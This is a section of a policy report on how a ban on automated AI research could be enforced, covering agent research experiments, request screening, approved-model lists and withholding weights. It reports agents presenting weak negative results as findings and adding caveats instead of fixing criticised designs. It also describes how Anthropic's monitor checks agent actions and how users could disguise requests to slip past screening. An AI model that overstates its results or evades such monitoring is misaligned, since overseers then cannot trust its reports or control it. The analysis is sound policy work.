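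In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What happened when agents worked alone

All these companies still employ many researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents could do without human researchers. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had written and submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work.

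The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

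Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Developers have since released stronger models. Still, the test is good evidence that in mid-2026 a covert project with no human experts would have struggled with open-ended research.

But a violator may not need open-ended research. Much of the work on training efficiency simply aims to reach the same score with less compute, and a program can check the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks of this type, including making GPT-2-class models train faster. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, nine agents with about $18,000 of compute, a sum a small group could afford, closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent.

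The smallest of these experiments need only one chip. In Autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the score improves. Karpathy reported that about twenty of the agent's changes also improved a model twice as deep. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level on eight H100s by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

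The search by Peng and colleagues at Meta used far more hardware. Its gains held up in a small language model but not in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proposed the changes in five parallel searches of 100 rounds each. The same method reduced prediction error by 8.78 percent in a model that handles images and text, compared with 5.05 percent when the team tested every idea in full training.

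These savings are much smaller than those from the transformer, and none of the experiments tested them at frontier scale. But the experiments do show that agents can already find the small, cumulative gains that a code reviewer would have the most trouble distinguishing from routine maintenance.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Inspectors could track this share at a declared company. If spending on staff fell while spending on chips rose, they would have a reason to ask how the company was using the chips.

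### Screening what people ask AI models to do

Many people use AI models through the developer's own service, so the developer can see every request. Peng's team relied on a model served this way. Scher proposes detecting banned research by running classifiers on users' requests, the models' answers and any tools the models use. AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, and he thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy.

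Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows that screening can work at a large scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. Raj reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to human reviewers. An enforcer could hardly check human researchers this closely. But these monitors look for dangerous behaviour by agents, not for better training methods, and the figures do not show how much they miss.

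Screening for banned research would require distinguishing it from ordinary programming, which often looks the same. Users could also disguise their purpose, which Scher compares to the tricks that already defeat some safety filters. He thinks proving to foreign inspectors that a company screens everything would be much harder than doing the screening. A government that wanted to cheat could exempt its own project from screening.

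Screening would therefore work best against people who have no comparable model of their own. They would have to use a weaker one or risk being noticed. Screening would not affect someone who runs an open-weight model on private chips, because no company would see the requests.

### Allowing only approved models

Inspectors could instead restrict which models run on declared chips. Scher considers a list of prohibited models, a limit on model size and a list of approved models. He favours the approved list because testers cannot prove that an unfamiliar model is unable to do banned research. A developer might qualify for the list by removing research material from the training data, training the model to refuse such work, or making it unlearn the skill, but none of these methods is reliable yet.

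Enforcement would also require proof of which model the chips were running, which is difficult to provide with current hardware and software. The nearest precedent is digital rights management, which uses encryption to stop people from copying films or software. Scher notes its poor record. Enforcement might be easier in a few large data centres under inspection than on millions of home devices, but the rule would cover only the chips that inspectors know about.

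An approved list would also need to exclude nearly every capable model. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. This involved training and experiments inside one company, but users of a banned model would probably also switch to the next best one. If the models that help Anthropic's researchers today stayed on the list, they could help violators too. Removing them would deprive millions of lawful users of programming tools they rely on, which makes a strict list politically difficult.

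### Withholding the weights of capable models

To run a model on private chips, an outsider needs its weights, the numerical values set during training. Scher suggests that governments restrict the release of weights for models able to do AI research, and that companies guard them better. He doubts that company security would stop a capable state. Withholding the weights would be more effective against academics and small groups, who would have to find someone willing to steal or leak them.

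Governments could go further and stop developers from building such models. Scher, for example, would limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors would need methods of verifying training data that are not ready. A low score also would not prove that a model lacked the ability, and another developer might bring out that ability with further training.

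Both measures have to come before a dangerous model is released, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. It is uncertain how much time remains. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. That comparison is based on people's votes for the answer they prefer, which are a poor guide to research ability. By most other measures, open models are four to ten months behind. If research ability follows the same pattern, an open-weight model comparable to the one that led 26 percent of Anthropic's work in August 2026 would appear between December 2026 and June 2027.

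That model would still need human supervision, so at least a few people would know about the project and might reveal it. Agents would also reduce the expertise those people needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, on a test of rerunning published research from its code and data, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. With such a system, a group could get a method from before the ban running without recruiting the experienced engineer they would once have needed.

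If a halt began after that release, withholding newer weights would still keep violators from getting a better model, and in a small project the quality of the model might matter more than the number of copies. But the group could use its own chips to keep running the model it had and to train it further for research. Screening and approved-model rules would not reach those chips, so inspectors would have to find the hardware or one of the few people who knew about it.
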